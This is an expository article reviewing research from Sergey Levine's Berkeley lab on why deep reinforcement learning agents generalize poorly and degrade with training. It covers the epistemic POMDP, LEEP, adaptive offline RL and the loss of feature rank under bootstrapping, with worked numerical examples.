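# Why deep reinforcement learning generalizes poorly and degrades with training: the analyses from Sergey Levine's lab at UC Berkeley

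## How value-based agents learn and where they fail

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to choose those actions or to estimate how good they are. It has produced programs that play video games from the screen image and others that control robots. But agents often do badly in situations only slightly different from the ones they trained in, and some get worse the longer they train.

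Between 2019 and 2023, the Robotic AI and Learning Lab (RAIL) at the University of California, Berkeley, published a series of papers on why these failures occur. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist who joined the Berkeley faculty in 2016, leads the lab. Most of the papers had co-authors at other institutions, including Google, Princeton, Stanford and Mila in Montreal.

### The decision problem

At each step the agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment returns a number, the reward $r$, and moves to a next state $s'$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$. What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

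$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

If the current state holds everything the agent needs to choose well, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, some memoryless policy, one that looks only at the current state, does as well as any policy that remembers the past. In many real tasks, the agent sees only part of the state, which makes the problem a partially observed MDP (POMDP). For example, a single frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked around this by feeding their network the last four frames at once.

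### Learning values from other values

Value-based methods learn a Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. Given the Q-function of the best possible policy, $Q^*$, acting well is easy: in each state, pick the action with the highest value. $Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right],$$

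where the expectation averages over the next states that might follow. In words, the value of an action now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action next.

The equation also serves as a learning rule. The algorithm starts with any guess for $Q$, computes the right-hand side from that guess, and uses the result as the next guess. When the values are stored in a table with one entry per state and action, each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to $Q^*$. Computing training targets from the current estimates is called bootstrapping.

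Tables are hopeless for images or robot joints, so deep methods replace the table with a network that has weights $\theta$, and train it to reduce the squared temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$L(\theta) = \sum \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a) \right)^2.$$

The bar over the second $Q$ marks the target network, a delayed copy of the network in training. Freezing the copy keeps the targets constant for a while. Unlike the label "cat" on a photograph, however, the targets all change when the copy is updated to match the original.

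A numerical example of one update shows why that matters. The last hidden layer of a value network outputs a list of numbers, the features $\phi(s,a)$. The final layer multiplies them by weights $w$ and adds the products to get the Q-value. Suppose there are two features and $w = (2,1)$. If the current state and action have features $(1,1)$, and the next state and its best action have features $(2,1)$, the current Q-value is 3 and the next is 5. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, so the TD error is 2.5.

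A gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error, changing only $w$, adds $0.1 \times 2.5 \times (1,1)$ to the weights. They become $(2.25, 1.25)$, and the current value rises to 3.5. In supervised learning, where a network fits fixed labels, the error would now be 2. Here the step also raises the next value, from 5 to 5.75, because both values use the same weights. Once the target network's weights match the new ones, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 5.75 = 6.175$ and the error is 2.675, larger than before the update. If an agent trained on this one transition forever, its values would grow without limit. Training on transitions that start from the next state normally prevents this by constraining that state's value too.

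### Five algorithms

Mnih and colleagues' deep Q-network (DQN) applies this approach to Atari games. It stores past transitions in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. It usually plays the action with the highest value but occasionally plays a random one to explore.

A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so finding the best one at each step is impractical. Soft actor-critic (SAC) therefore trains one network, the actor, to propose actions and another, the critic, to estimate Q-values (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, 2018). It also rewards the actor for entropy, meaning randomness in its choices, which encourages exploration.

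DQN and SAC are off-policy methods, meaning they can learn from data that an older or different policy collected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. It collects a batch of experience with its current policy, makes several passes over it, and then collects another. PPO also clips its objective, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its value when the batch was collected. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty.

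The last two algorithms are for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2019) introduced random ensemble mixture (REM), which gives one network many output heads (200 in the main experiments), each estimating the Q-values separately, and trains a new random weighted average of the heads on every batch. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty to the TD loss that lowers the values of actions the learned policy favours and raises the values of actions in the dataset. With a large enough penalty, the policy's estimated value provably does not exceed its true value, up to a chosen probability of error.

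### Fixed data and unseen actions

Every off-policy method requires a choice of how much to train on the data already collected. The update-to-data ratio measures this as the number of gradient updates per step of new experience. A higher ratio should, in principle, extract more from each step. DQN's standard ratio on Atari is low, at one update for every four steps, or 0.25, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) note in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Offline learning is the extreme case, because updates continue without any new experience.

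Bootstrapping is a particular problem in offline RL because the next states $s'$ in the targets all come from the dataset, but the learned policy chooses the next actions $a'$, which may not. Since the policy selects actions with high Q-values, it drifts towards those whose values the network has overestimated. An online agent would try such an action, get a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, identifies this mismatch between the learned policy and the data-collecting policy as the field's key challenge, and CQL addresses it.

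Actions that the data-collecting policy would never take are out-of-distribution. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, drew attention to a wider category, out-of-sample actions, which are absent from the dataset. Suppose that in some state the data-collecting policy goes left 70% of the time, goes right 30% of the time and never jumps, and that the dataset contains a single visit to that state, on which it went left. Jumping and going right are both out-of-sample, but only jumping is out-of-distribution. A target that uses the value of going right still relies on an estimate that no observed reward has corrected. In large state spaces most states appear only once, so a method can keep its policy close to the data and still compute many of its targets from out-of-sample actions.

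### Two failures

An agent generalizes poorly when it does well in its training situations but badly in new ones of the same kind, such as unseen levels of a video game. It degrades when its performance falls as it keeps training on the same task and data. The two problems can need different remedies. For example, more varied training levels might help an agent generalize but not stop its value network from deteriorating after many updates.

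In supervised learning, a model that fits its training set well usually does well on test examples from the same distribution, provided the network suits the task. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that in reinforcement learning, the best policy for the training situations can do poorly in new ones even when they come from the same distribution. They attribute this to limited training data, which turn a fully visible task into a partly hidden one that they call the epistemic POMDP.

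Modern networks tend to generalize well, even though they have far more weights than they need to fit their data and could in theory memorize it without learning anything useful. The usual explanation is implicit regularization, meaning that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data equally well. Longer training does not typically make these networks forget what they have learned.

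Value networks trained offline can get worse with more training. Agarwal and colleagues trained agents on the recorded experience of DQN players, using 50 million transitions for each of 60 Atari games. One of these agents, REM, beat the fully trained DQN agent on 49 of the games, but after a certain number of updates the agents' scores began to fall. The researchers tested the agents in the live game and kept the best scores, which someone with only a dataset could not do. They described the decline as overfitting, "analogous to supervised learning". The *DR3* paper argues instead that this sort of decline is not typical of large supervised networks, so something about TD learning must be responsible. RAIL's later explanations point to a falling effective rank of the features and to targets that depend on unseen actions.

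### The 2019 diagnosis

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) was the lab's first systematic attempt to find the cause. The researchers built eight environments small enough for a computer to calculate the true Q-function exactly: four gridworlds, a chain of states in which one wrong move sends the agent back to the start, simplified versions of two classic control problems (swinging up a pendulum and driving a weak car up a hill), and a random graph of 256 states. Knowing the true Q-function let them measure a network's error and identify which part of the method caused it.

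Levine's lab compared three versions of fitted Q-iteration, a simplified relative of DQN that computes a set of targets and fits the network to them before computing new ones. The exact version used the true dynamics and every state and action, so its only errors came from the network. The sampled version learned from a limited number of transitions, which added sampling error. The third version drew its samples from a replay memory, much as DQN does.

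**Network size.** The convergence proof for tables no longer holds when a network only approximates each set of targets, and small errors can accumulate. If every round of fitting is off by at most $\delta$, the final error can reach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times $\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. Textbooks also contain small examples, similar to the two-feature calculation above, in which the values grow forever. Fu and colleagues saw such divergence in only 0.9% of their runs with networks. Small networks instead settled on poor answers, often much worse than the best Q-function the same network could represent. Large networks mostly closed this gap. Fu and colleagues suggest that small networks do worse because bootstrapping requires a network to represent every intermediate Q-function on the way to the solution as well as the solution itself.

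To measure overfitting, the team recorded the sequence of Q-functions from a normal run, then refitted each one with different amounts of data and computed the exact error. More data gave lower error and better policies. Taking too few gradient steps slowed learning, while with too many the agent often improved quickly at first and then did worse. The same decline appeared on two simulated robots with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm similar to SAC, though the replay memory in that test held only 20,000 transitions, which makes overfitting more likely.

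The team then tested how much it would help to stop each round of fitting at the best point. They let each round run to completion and used the known answers to pick the best intermediate network. They call the improvement "modest" where they report the result but describe "huge" benefits in their conclusion. "Modest" fits the experiment better. The experiment does not show whether the gain was modest because overfitting to the current targets is a limited part of the problem, or because damage builds up across rounds in a way that stopping early within a round cannot undo.

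Fu and colleagues tested whether training is unstable because the targets and data keep changing, as many researchers had thought. Slowing the targets down by averaging them with older ones only delayed learning in most cases, though it helped the two smallest networks slightly. The size of the shift in the training distribution between rounds also did not predict how well the agent did.

The breadth of the data mattered more. In the exact version, the best results came from weightings that covered many states and actions, and training only on what the current policy would visit was not always best. The advantage of breadth was less clear in tests with sampling error. With a replay memory and the larger of two networks, uniform weighting scored 0.25 on a scale where the optimal policy scores 1, while weighting by the current policy's visits scored 0.39. The two best methods, which scored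 0.49 and 0.51, concentrated on transitions with large TD errors. The higher score came from a variant of the team's own method, which also limits how far the chosen samples can differ from the rest of the memory.

They recommended keeping the network large and choosing the number of gradient steps carefully. They based this on measurements of errors and returns, mostly for two-layer networks in small environments, and did not track how the features changed during training. One drawback is that making fewer updates per step of experience requires collecting more experience, which is slow and expensive on a real robot and impossible offline.

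## Generalization as a hidden-information problem: the epistemic POMDP

To find out why agents fail in new situations, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification, where ordinary training generalizes well, into a reinforcement learning task. In each episode, the agent sees one picture from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images in ten categories, and guesses its label. If the guess is wrong, the agent receives a reward of -1 and guesses again on the same picture, up to 20 times. The episode ends with a reward of 0 when it guesses correctly.

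The team trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess on every remaining turn. The agent had no memory and always picked the highest-valued action, so the same picture always produced the same guess. This doesn't hurt performance on the training pictures, because the agent learns their labels and doesn't need a second guess. The replay memory already contained every possible guess for every training picture, so poor exploration didn't cause the failure.

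Two simple variants matched DQN's training performance and did better on new pictures. One used DQN's first guess and, if it was wrong, chose labels at random. The other used an ordinary classifier and tried each label once, from most to least likely.

### The hidden environment

Each picture fully determines its label, so the task is an MDP. But many labelling rules fit the 10,000 training examples and disagree about new pictures. The agent doesn't know which rule is true, and a wrong guess gives it some information.

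Ghosh and colleagues formalize this with Bayesian probability. A prior $P(M)$ assigns a probability to each environment $M$ the agent might face. The training data $D$ turn it into a posterior $P(M \mid D)$, which favours the environments that fit the data. In the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins by drawing one environment from the posterior. The agent acts in that environment until the episode ends and observes its states, but never learns which environment it is in. A policy's return is therefore an average over the posterior:

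$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[ J_M(\pi) \right],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$.

The right-hand side is also the expected return at test time, given the data, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the best policy for generalizing. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it requires a well-specified prior, meaning that the true environment is a draw from $P(M)$. If the prior treats a common type of maze as nearly impossible, the optimal policy for the epistemic POMDP may do badly in real mazes. Nobody can write down an accurate prior for video games or robots, so practical methods have to approximate.

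Researchers in Bayesian reinforcement learning had long used this construction to study how an agent should explore a single unknown task. Ghosh and colleagues applied it to agents that train on some situations and then get one episode in a new situation, which leaves little time to benefit from exploration.

Suppose, for example, that the posterior for one picture gives "shirt" a probability of 0.64 and "coat" 0.36. An agent that always guesses "shirt" makes 20 wrong guesses if the answer is "coat", so its expected number of wrong guesses is $0.36 \times 20 = 7.2$.

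A memoryless agent can do better by guessing at random. If it picks the correct label with probability $q$ on each turn, it makes $(1-q)/q$ wrong guesses on average (the limit of 20 hardly matters here). The best probabilities turn out to be proportional to the square roots of the posterior probabilities, 0.8 and 0.6, which gives 4/7 for "shirt" and 3/7 for "coat". The expected number of wrong guesses is then

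$$0.64 \times \tfrac{3}{4} + 0.36 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = 0.96.$$

An agent with memory says "shirt" first and "coat" if that fails, and makes 0.36 wrong guesses on average. If the episode ended after one guess, as in supervised learning, always saying "shirt" would be best, so the difference comes entirely from being able to guess again.

In this example, randomness alone removes most of the loss. Even a coin flip between the two labels would average only one wrong guess.

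### When ordinary policies fail

If a single policy is optimal in every environment that the data allow, the agent can follow it, and standard methods are enough. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in nearly all of them can still do worse on average than acting at random. Suppose the agent can "stay", for a reward of 0, or "switch". In 99% of the possible environments the reward for switching is 1 per step, and in the other 1% it is −199. Always switching is optimal with 99% probability, yet its average reward is −1 per step. Choosing between the two actions at random gives an average of −0.5.

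The best memoryless policy may even consist of actions that aren't optimal in any possible environment. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and two kinds of switch. Switch 1 gives a reward of 1 in environment A and −2 in environment B, and switch 2 does the reverse. Either switch loses 0.5 per step on average, so a memoryless agent should always stay, even though staying is never the best action in either environment. An agent with memory could do much better by trying one switch, seeing the reward, and then using whichever switch gives 1 on every later step.

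The researchers give a more intuitive example of a robot that feeds otters in zoos. To find the otters, it can read a map that marks their enclosure or peek through windows. Peeking works 95% of the time. The map is better in every training zoo because the robot has learned to read those maps perfectly, but peeking is better in new zoos if the robot misreads more than 5% of their maps.

The agent should be random only where it is uncertain, so adding randomness everywhere, as entropy regularization does in PPO and SAC, isn't a general solution. For example, suppose an agent moves down a tree of left and right turns, with a reward at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row, and returns to the top after each miss. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the top and then keeps going that way, so it succeeds on half its attempts. If the tree has 20 levels and the policy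 also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later level, its success rate falls to about 7%. A policy with no randomness always ends at the same place, so it never finds the reward in at least one of the two environments. Entropy regularization produces the right amount of randomness for certain goal-reaching problems, but only under one particular posterior.

These proofs show that standard methods have no general guarantee, but they don't show that the methods usually fail. The 99% example only works if the rare loss is more than 99 times as large as the usual gain. But ordinary tasks can also produce large losses when an agent gets stuck and is penalized for the same mistake on every turn.

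### LEEP: an approximate solution

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP (LEEP), approximates the posterior with a few samples, each made by drawing training levels at random with replacement. Each sample represents one environment consistent with the training data, and LEEP trains a separate policy $\pi_i$ on it.

At test time the agent needs a single policy $\pi$. Its average return over the $n$ samples, $J(\pi)$, satisfies

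$$J(\pi) \ge \bar{J} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar{d}.$$

Here $\bar{J}$ is the average return of the separate policies, each on its own sample, and $r_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. The last term, $\bar{d}$, measures how far $\pi$ is from the separate policies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and $\bar{d}$ is its square root, averaged over the states that each $\pi_i$ visits and then over the samples. So if each policy does well on its own levels and $\pi$ imitates all of them closely, $\pi$ does well across the samples.

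Policies that train separately may become too different for one policy to imitate them all. LEEP therefore trains them together and penalizes each for disagreeing with the combined policy. With a large enough penalty, the optimal solution to this joint problem gives the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments. To see why, suppose all $n$ policies were copies of that best policy. They would agree perfectly and incur no penalty. The joint solution must score at least as well as these copies, and by the inequality above, the combined policy's return is at least the joint solution's score.

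The working version uses four policies, each trained with PPO, and penalizes the divergence with a weight of 1. The proof uses the square root of the divergence, with a weight that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the algorithm the team tested.

To combine the policies, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. Averaging would give left 0.7 and right 0.3, but taking the maximum gives each 0.5. If all four go left with probability 0.9, the combined policy does too. The rule adds randomness where the policies disagree, which is roughly what a memoryless agent should do according to the theory.

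### Results on unseen game levels

The team tested LEEP on Procgen, a benchmark of video games with procedurally generated levels. They chose four games in which earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores, trained on 200 levels at the easy setting, and repeated each run with five random seeds. LEEP scored higher than entropy-regularized PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish it matched PPO, with less variation between seeds.

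In a harder run with only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test score fell during training until it was below that of the untrained, random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. One explanation, based on the epistemic POMDP, is that a random agent sometimes finds the exit by chance, while a confident agent that misreads a maze can stay stuck.

Tests of LEEP variants on Maze and Heist help show what each part of the method contributes. An ensemble of four policies trained without the disagreement penalty beat PPO on Maze but did not beat LEEP, so part of the gain comes from using an ensemble, which often helps in supervised learning too. Averaging the policies worked worse than the maximum rule. Distral, an older method with a similar structure that trains linked policies on different tasks, sped up learning on the training levels but didn't improve generalization as LEEP did.

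The results support the theory only indirectly. LEEP has no memory, although in theory the best policy usually needs it. Its four resampled sets of levels approximate the posterior only crudely, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, but GPU memory kept them from using more policies. They chose the penalty weight by trying four values on Maze, so Heist and Dodgeball are the cleaner tests. Higher scores alone don't show that LEEP acts more randomly where it is uncertain. The penalty may help for another reason, such as keeping each policy from fitting its own levels too closely.

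### Exploration as another explanation

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue instead that agents generalize poorly because they explore too little during training. In their simplest experiment, an agent learns to get from one corner of a 5×5 grid to a goal in an adjacent corner, and is then tested from a third corner. The agent stores its values in a table, so the result can't be due to neural networks. Agents that explored with occasional random moves and agents that sought out rarely tried actions both learned the training route. Only the second group reliably found the best route from the new start, because they had learned about squares that the training route never crosses.

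For larger problems, the researchers built exploration via distributional ensemble (EDE), which trains several value estimators and steers the agent towards actions for which their estimates differ. On new Procgen levels, EDE achieved almost three times the median score of QR-DQN, the DQN variant it builds on. It also scored 11.7% on Crafter, a survival game, compared with 4.3% for the same agent with its original exploration method. But Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so that result reflects faster learning more than generalization from limited data.

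*Explore-Go* (2024) disputes part of the interpretation, attributing some of the benefit of exploration to better representations. When a network processes similar-looking states in similar ways, visiting more of them also improves its internal representation.

Exploration reduces uncertainty during training, while the epistemic POMDP describes how to act on the uncertainty that remains. In the grid, the agent could have visited every square it needed, and a memoryless policy would then have been enough. In the FashionMNIST task, the agent had already seen the outcome of every guess on every training picture, but it still failed on new ones. Jiang and colleagues describe exploration as complementary to other approaches.

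### Adapting after offline training

An offline agent can't explore during training, so it may remain very uncertain about its environment. Most offline methods, including CQL, respond by staying close to the actions in the dataset. In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue that the agent should instead adapt its behaviour to what it observes after deployment. They prove that for some datasets even the best memoryless policy does far worse than an adaptive one.

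The APE-V algorithm trains several value functions, each representing one environment consistent with the data. It starts each episode by giving them equal weight. After every step, it multiplies each weight by $e^{-\delta^2}$, where $\delta$ is that function's TD error on the new transition, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If one of two functions has an error of 0 and the other an error of 1, their weights move from 0.5 each to about 0.73 and 0.27. The policy receives the state and the weights, and learns to choose actions with a high weighted average value. The TD error is a convenient but imperfect substitute for the probability of the observed transition, because a value function can be consistent with its own predictions and still be wrong.

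The clearest gains came in a task designed to require adaptation. The agent must leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked, and a photograph indicates which one. A memoryless agent that misclassifies the photograph keeps trying the same locked door. APE-V often escaped even when only one of its value functions had classified the photograph correctly.

On an offline version of Procgen's Maze with 200 training levels, APE-V solved 31% of new mazes, compared with 23% for a cautious version of the same method. With 1,000 levels the figures were 79% and 75%, a difference no larger than the reported uncertainty over four seeds. Gains were also small on D4RL, a standard set of offline datasets from simulated robots. Ghosh and colleagues suggest this is because those datasets rarely leave the agent with several clearly different possibilities to choose between.

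*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps an existing offline policy and adds planning at test time. A recurrent network turns the episode so far into a probability distribution over possible environments. The planner draws several environments from this distribution, simulates action sequences that the offline policy proposes, and averages the sequences, giving more weight to those that earn more reward. The process repeats with each new observation.

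Jeong and colleagues report that their planner improved five offline algorithms by an average of 11.6% across 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 5.3% for LOOP, a planner that doesn't update its beliefs about the environment. They also tested conditions with more uncertainty. When a simulated two-legged walker started from unfamiliar positions, a CQL policy scored 65.0 alone, 86.0 with LOOP and 92.6 with the new planner. On a steep slope absent from the training data, another robot's return rose from 2,123 to 3,245 with LOOP and to 6,238 with the new planner. When LOOP was given 16 times as many simulated sequences, to match the new planner's computation, it still scored lower on the walker but did almost as well on a hopping robot. The new planner still penalizes actions whose outcomes its models disagree about, so its success doesn't show that caution is unnecessary.

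Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) removed that penalty in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, learns 100 models of the environment and trains an agent with memory on simulated episodes, each generated by a single model. Without a penalty, the agent tends to overestimate the value of actions it has never seen. NEUBAY limits this by simulating hundreds of steps where its models agree well enough. A value estimate at the end of $H$ simulated steps is multiplied by $\gamma^H$ in the target, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, an error in that estimate shrinks to 95% of its size after 5 steps and 13% after 200.

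The researchers also compared NEUBAY with a memoryless version, a more direct test of the theory than LEEP could provide. The table gives average scores on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a strong reference policy scores 100. The averages exclude tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Benchmark | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 75.8 |
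| NeoRL walking and running (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Adroit object manipulation (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze navigation (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 1.3 |

Memory was decisive in the mazes but made little difference, or slightly hurt performance, in the locomotion tasks. The comparison somewhat favours memory, because the team tested the agent without memory using most of the settings they had tuned for the full agent.

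NEUBAY set new best scores on 7 of 33 datasets, but cautious methods did better on average. The best cautious method scored 83.6 on the D4RL locomotion tasks, compared with 80.1 for NEUBAY. The gap was much larger across all six AntMaze datasets, at 64.9 to 28.8. NEUBAY was weakest on narrow datasets, where it ranked among the best methods on only 3 of 15. Adding a penalty raised its score on one of these, a hopping task, from 54.2 to 105.8. The researchers also tuned the settings for each dataset by running the agent in the real environment, which is common in this field but not possible in true offline use.

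In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for adaptive training when a policy will keep learning from experience after deployment, but accept that some caution may still be necessary. Exact posteriors remain intractable and the choice of prior is unresolved, though the researchers suggest that large models pretrained on many environments could supply one. They also propose scoring agents over several episodes in the same environment, with memory carried from each episode to the next, because existing benchmarks rarely measure whether an offline agent improves as it interacts.

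## Loss of feature rank as the cause of degradation

Kumar and colleagues examined the value network's features, which the 2019 diagnosis had not done, and found that they often used fewer independent directions as training went on. They called this implicit under-parameterization, because a large network starts to behave like a small one.

Loss of feature rank can matter because Q-values are weighted sums of the features. Suppose two state-action pairs have features $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. The second Q-value is twice the first whatever the weights are, so the network can't produce values of 3 and 4 unless its features change.

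### Effective rank

To count the directions in use, the researchers take a batch of 2,048 state-action pairs and put their features in a matrix $\Phi$, one row per pair. The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$, measure how far the features extend along each of $d$ perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of the sum:

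$$\text{srank}(\Phi) = \min\left\{ k : \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d} \ge 0.99 \right\}.$$

If the singular values are 100, 50, 1, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two add up to 150 of the total 151.5, just over 99%, so the effective rank is 2. If they are 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20, the first four add up to only 130 of 150, about 87%, so the effective rank is 5.

### Evidence that rank falls with performance

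The researchers trained DQN offline on Atari games, using 5% of each game's recorded experience. After an early learning period, the effective rank dropped, often to between 20 and 100 for a layer with 512 features. Returns generally fell as the rank did, and the drop in rank tended to begin near the point of best performance. Using four times as much data did not prevent the drop in rank.

CQL showed a similar decline. Since CQL keeps its policy close to the data, Kumar and colleagues concluded that a mismatch between the policy and the dataset wasn't the cause. But they noted that such a policy might still pick actions missing from the dataset, a possibility that the *DR3* paper later treated as central.

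In online training on Atari, more updates per step of experience made the rank fall earlier and worsened performance. The same happened with Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. When SAC controlled simulated robots, more updates lowered both rank and return on the Ant task, but on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d the rank rose and the agent did well even with many updates.

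The team tested whether the features could still represent $Q^*$ in a gridworld of 256 cells, which is small enough to compute $Q^*$ exactly. As the rank fell, the best possible final layer fit $Q^*$ increasingly poorly. When every cell had its own separate input, the rank barely fell and the fit improved.

Several further experiments pointed to bootstrapping as the cause:

- The rank still fell in the gridworld when the researchers restarted the network from random weights before each round of fitting, so damage carried over in the weights can't be the whole explanation.
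- It also fell when the network only had to evaluate a fixed policy.
- When they trained the network on the returns actually observed in the data, with no bootstrapping, the rank rose and then levelled off.
- It did not fall much in the gridworld when the targets were the exact values of a policy that kept changing.

Feature rank also falls outside reinforcement learning, however. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports sharp falls in image classifiers, using a different measure of effective rank, and links them to better generalization. Kumar and colleagues also accept that some loss of rank usually helps in supervised learning, but they claim that bootstrapping can lower rank too much.

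### Two models of rank loss

The team analysed two simplified versions of the problem, both with a fixed dataset and a fixed policy to evaluate.

The first replaces the network with kernel regression, which predicts a value from the values of similar examples. Each round fits the current targets $y_k$ with a penalty of strength $c$ that favours smooth functions, as a stand-in for gradient descent that stops early. The solution is

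$$Q_{k+1} = A\,y_k, \qquad A = G(cI + G)^{-1},$$

where $G$ records how similar the examples are to one another. Along a direction in which $G$ has eigenvalue $g$, the fit keeps a fraction $g/(g+c)$ of the target. With $c = 1$, a direction with $g = 9$ keeps 90% and one with $g = 1/9$ keeps 10%.

Because each round's targets use the previous round's values, these reductions accumulate. Writing $R$ for the rewards and $P^\pi$ for the probabilities of moving between state-action pairs, and starting from values of zero, repeated fitting gives

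$$Q_{k+1} = A M_k R, \qquad M_k = I + S + S^2 + \dots + S^{k-1}, \qquad S = \gamma P^\pi A.$$

In the simplest case, where $S$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, each singular value $\sigma$ of $S$ becomes $(1-\sigma^k)/(1-\sigma)$ in $M_k$. For $\sigma = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, both results start at 1, reach about 6.5 and 1.1 after ten rounds, and eventually approach 10 and 1.1. The small singular value shrinks relative to the large one, so the effective rank of $M_k$ never rises. For normal matrices, a wider class, the theorem guarantees this only along an infinite sequence of rounds, and the rank can rise temporarily in between.

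The theorem describes $M_k$, the map from rewards to values, not the features of a real network. It also does not show that the decline is harmful. When $c = 0$, the fit is exact and the values converge to the correct ones, but the singular values of $M_k$ still spread apart in the same way.

The second model is a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. The researchers show that in this model, large singular values of the features tend to grow faster than small ones during each round. In a five-layer network, a singular value $\sigma$ grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma^{1.5}$, so a singular value of 4 grows eight times as fast as a singular value of 1 if the gradient is the same for both.

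To follow the effect across rounds, they assume that each round ends at the minimum of the TD error plus $\lambda_k$ times the effective rank. This gives the bound

$$\text{srank}_k \le \text{srank}_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\lVert Q_j - y_j \rVert}{\lambda_j}.$$

Here $c_j$ is the most that the rewards and transitions can add to the rank in round $j$, and $\lVert Q_j - y_j \rVert$ is the error left after fitting. Near the correct solution, the new targets almost equal the old values, so the network could keep its weights. The rank then doesn't need to rise, and $c_j$ is zero. But if a slightly worse fit has a lower rank, optimizing the assumed objective selects that fit, and the next round starts from it. The rank can therefore keep falling over successive rounds as the network approaches the correct solution.

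Besides linearity, this result assumes very small gradient steps, matching singular values in all layers but the last, and a network able to represent every set of targets. Its main weakness is the rank penalty, because the researchers acknowledge that the true form of gradient descent's bias is unknown. The proof therefore shows how a bias toward low rank would compound under bootstrapping, but not how strong that bias is in DQN.

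### A penalty on uneven features

If low rank causes poor performance, raising it should help. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to the TD loss, with a weight of 0.001, equal to

$$\sigma_{\max}^2(\Phi) - \sigma_{\min}^2(\Phi).$$

The penalty pushes the largest singular value down and the smallest up. It is about 10,000 for the uneven list above and 1,200 for the even one.

| Agent on 16 Atari games | Median change in score | Games improved |
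|---|---|---|
| Offline DQN | +74.5% | 16 |
| Offline CQL | +14.1% | 11 |
| Online Rainbow, 4 updates per step | +20.6% | 12 |
| Online DQN | −11.5% | not reported |

The offline DQN result is strong evidence that something about the features was limiting the agent. It doesn't show that the limit was low rank, because the penalty lowers the largest singular value, which also restrains the size of the features and therefore of the Q-values. The researchers write that the penalty "only addresses a symptom". They describe rank loss as strongly associated with poor performance and don't claim that it is the only problem in deep Q-learning.

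### Rank and performance in broader tests

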